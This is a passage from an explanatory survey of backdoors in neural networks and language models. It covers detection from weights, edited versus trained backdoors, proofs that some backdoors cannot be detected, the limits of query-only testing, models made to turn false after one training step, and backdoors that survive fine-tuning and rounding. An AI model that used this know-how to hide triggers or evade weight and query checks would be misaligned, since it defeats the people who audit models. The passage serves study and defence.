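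A backdoor that is hard to notice in an image classifier's inputs or internal features can still be obvious in its weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 defences against 12 attacks designed to use inconspicuous triggers or to make triggered images look normal in the network's internal features. The attacks still left prominent backdoor-related units, and defences that examined or adjusted the weights could usually disable the backdoors. Most of those defences prune suspicious units or fine-tune the network without first proving that a backdoor exists, which may be enough for an owner who mainly wants a safe model.

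### Do these methods find edited backdoors?

Zhong and Raghunathan, Khilar, and Bullwinkel and colleagues all tested backdoors that came from training. Whether their methods would find a backdoor that someone wrote directly into the weights depends on which traces each method uses.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner seems the least likely to work on edited models. An edited model was never trained on poisoned examples, so the scanner could not extract any from it to find candidate phrases to test. The other signs might still appear if someone supplied the trigger, but an edit that works through a few feed-forward units, like Lazarus, need not change attention the way training does.

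Zhong and Raghunathan's method could work even better on a rank-one edit. If that edit is the only difference from the base model, the sum for ΔW has a single term, which is the backdoor. Their method examines two tables in each layer, one of which is the table that Meng and colleagues' method rewrites, but it would miss an edit to a table it doesn't examine.

Khilar's method examines the tables that receive a token in the early layers. It would probably miss BadEdit's changes, which are to tables on the output side, and Liu and colleagues' edits, which were nearly all in the last block.

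Anyone who has the base model can check much more simply, though, by comparing the weights. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight a little, so a model that differs from its base in only seven units is very suspicious. An edit that changes few weights is therefore easier to spot, but only for someone who has the original.

Training a backdoor into a model also differs in theory from writing one directly into its weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who install a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model then has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

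Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, which usually means someone has already noticed it. The proof also doesn't cover weights that an attacker writes directly, because information about the rule can then reach the model without passing through labels.

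### When no test of the weights is enough

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. Their proof covers simple networks whose first-layer weights are random. The attacker draws these weights from a slightly different distribution that favours a secret direction, and can later change the network's answer by moving an input along that direction. Cryptographers believe no efficient program can find one hidden direction among so many.

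In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of guarantee to already-trained image classifiers by comparing the altered model with a copy of the original with random noise added.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee, which holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power. If the first layer turns n inputs into m outputs, no test can beat guessing by more than about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, this limit is about 0.1, so "undetectable" here means hard to detect reliably.

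| Result | Networks covered | Observer | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer with random weights | Limited computing power | Certain lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Limited computing power | Finding a sparse hidden direction in noise is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and whole-number inputs, whose later layers roughly preserve distances | Unlimited computing power | None for undetectability |

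Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor lets the attacker take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the network's answer. Their proof that nobody else can find such pairs relies on a cryptographic assumption. Without a guarantee of this kind, a backdoor may give its maker no special power. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor's.

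The same secret has a harmless use. The trainer can prove that they trained the model by showing the matching pair of inputs, which only they can produce.

None of these proofs applies to a current language model, and someone who has the original file can still detect a change by comparing the two files. But the proofs show that a clean result from a weight scanner cannot rule out every backdoor, however good scanners become.

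### Only asking questions

Someone who can only query a model has much less information for detecting a change. On five backdoored language models, Zhong and Raghunathan compared their weight-based method with BEAT, which uses only queries. With false alarms limited to 2% of ordinary prompts, BEAT caught 0% to 17% of triggered prompts, while their method caught 98.7% to 100%. BEAT's developers had reported much better results, but on a smaller and less varied set of ordinary prompts.

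Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors cannot feasibly be found by querying the model. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The altered classifier checks whether a few unimportant digits of each application form a valid digital signature. If they do, it reverses its decision, and otherwise it gives the same answer as the original. Only the company has the key needed to produce valid signatures, so the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the two classifiers give different answers.

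This construction comes closer than any experiment to the ideal backdoor, which leaves the model's output unchanged on every ordinary input. In practice, inputs that nearly match the trigger don't activate it either, because a signature with one wrong digit is invalid. The proof covers any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. But the altered network needs extra machinery to check signatures, which is more than a small weight change, and the guarantee doesn't hold against someone who can inspect the weights.

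A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input before the classifier processes it, so that an easily disrupted trigger no longer works. The user has to know roughly how large the trigger could be. If it is larger than expected, the noise needed to disrupt it may also cause errors on ordinary inputs.

### One training step away

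Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of querying can show how a model will behave after a single step of further training, so even a model that answers every question well may stop doing so after an update.

Networks with identical outputs can respond differently to training. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so querying cannot reveal which pair it has. If the input is 1, the loss rises at the same rate as the output, and training takes one step of size 0.01, then each weight falls by 0.01 times the other weight. Weights of 1 and 1 both become 0.99, which gives an output of about 0.98, while weights of 10 and 0.1 become 9.999 and 0, which gives an output of 0.

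Bakman and colleagues show that, for any unwanted answer and almost any training data, there is a network that gives the same outputs as a well-behaved one but produces the unwanted answer after one training step on that data. The proof requires spare hidden units and some mild technical conditions. It does not show that ordinary training produces such networks.

They also trained two language models to be fragile in this way. One test measured accuracy on trivia questions before and after a single training step on 32 harmless examples. The fragile models learned to give false answers after a step on one particular set of examples. The table shows how far this carried over to other sets.

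| Examples used for the step | Llama 3.2 3B, original | Llama 3.2 3B, fragile | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 54.9% | 63.5% | 61.4% |
| The set used to make the model fragile | 58.2% | 6.2% | 67.2% | 12.6% |
| Others from the same collection | 57.8% | 8.1% | 66.9% | 14.1% |
| A different collection of instructions | 57.5% | 52.6% | 66.6% | 18.5% |
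| School mathematics | 57.8% | 54.9% | 64.5% | 52.8% |

The effect was large when the examples resembled those the researchers had prepared the fragile model for, but it mostly disappeared with mathematics problems. It also failed to appear at a tenth of the step size, even when the researchers trained the models for that size. The fragile models' outputs were not identical to the originals', so very thorough testing might have detected the difference.

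One of the researchers writes in a post, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, that such extreme fragility is unlikely to arise by accident. Whoever updates a model should still test it again afterwards, because the proof concerns only the limits of tests run before the update.

### Fine-tuning and rounding

Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to erase a backdoor. After Khilar trained 17 backdoored models on clean data for one full pass, the attack success rate still averaged 99%. BadEdit's backdoors also largely survived further training on clean data. This may be because clean text rarely activates the units that detect the trigger, so training on it changes them little.

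Results for image classifiers are more mixed. Xu and colleagues found that specialised fine-tuning defences disabled many common backdoors, but Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not reliably disable theirs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature-based backdoor can survive gradient training, but leave open whether their backdoors hidden in random weights can.

A very small edit can survive rounding to fewer bits if it is spread over many weights. In the 8-bit format described earlier, a table whose largest weight is 0.5 has steps of about 0.004, so adding 0.001 to a single weight usually has no effect after rounding. But if someone adds 0.001 to each of 1,000 weights that lie at random positions between steps, about a quarter of them will round one step higher than they would have. The total change is then about 250 × 0.004 = 1, the same as before rounding.

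With 4-bit weights, the steps are about 0.07 and only about 14 of the 1,000 weights move. The total change still averages 1 but typically varies by about a quarter. Rounding therefore adds noise to an edit made of many small changes but doesn't cancel it. An edit that changes a few weights by several steps should survive rounding more easily. A real backdoor could still fail if the noise weakens its response to the trigger too much. There seems to be little direct evidence for edited language models.

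Rounding a model's weights can also bring out bad behaviour. Bakman and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers prepared models to misbehave after rounding. Tests of the full-precision model can miss this, so it is safer to test the rounded version that people will use.
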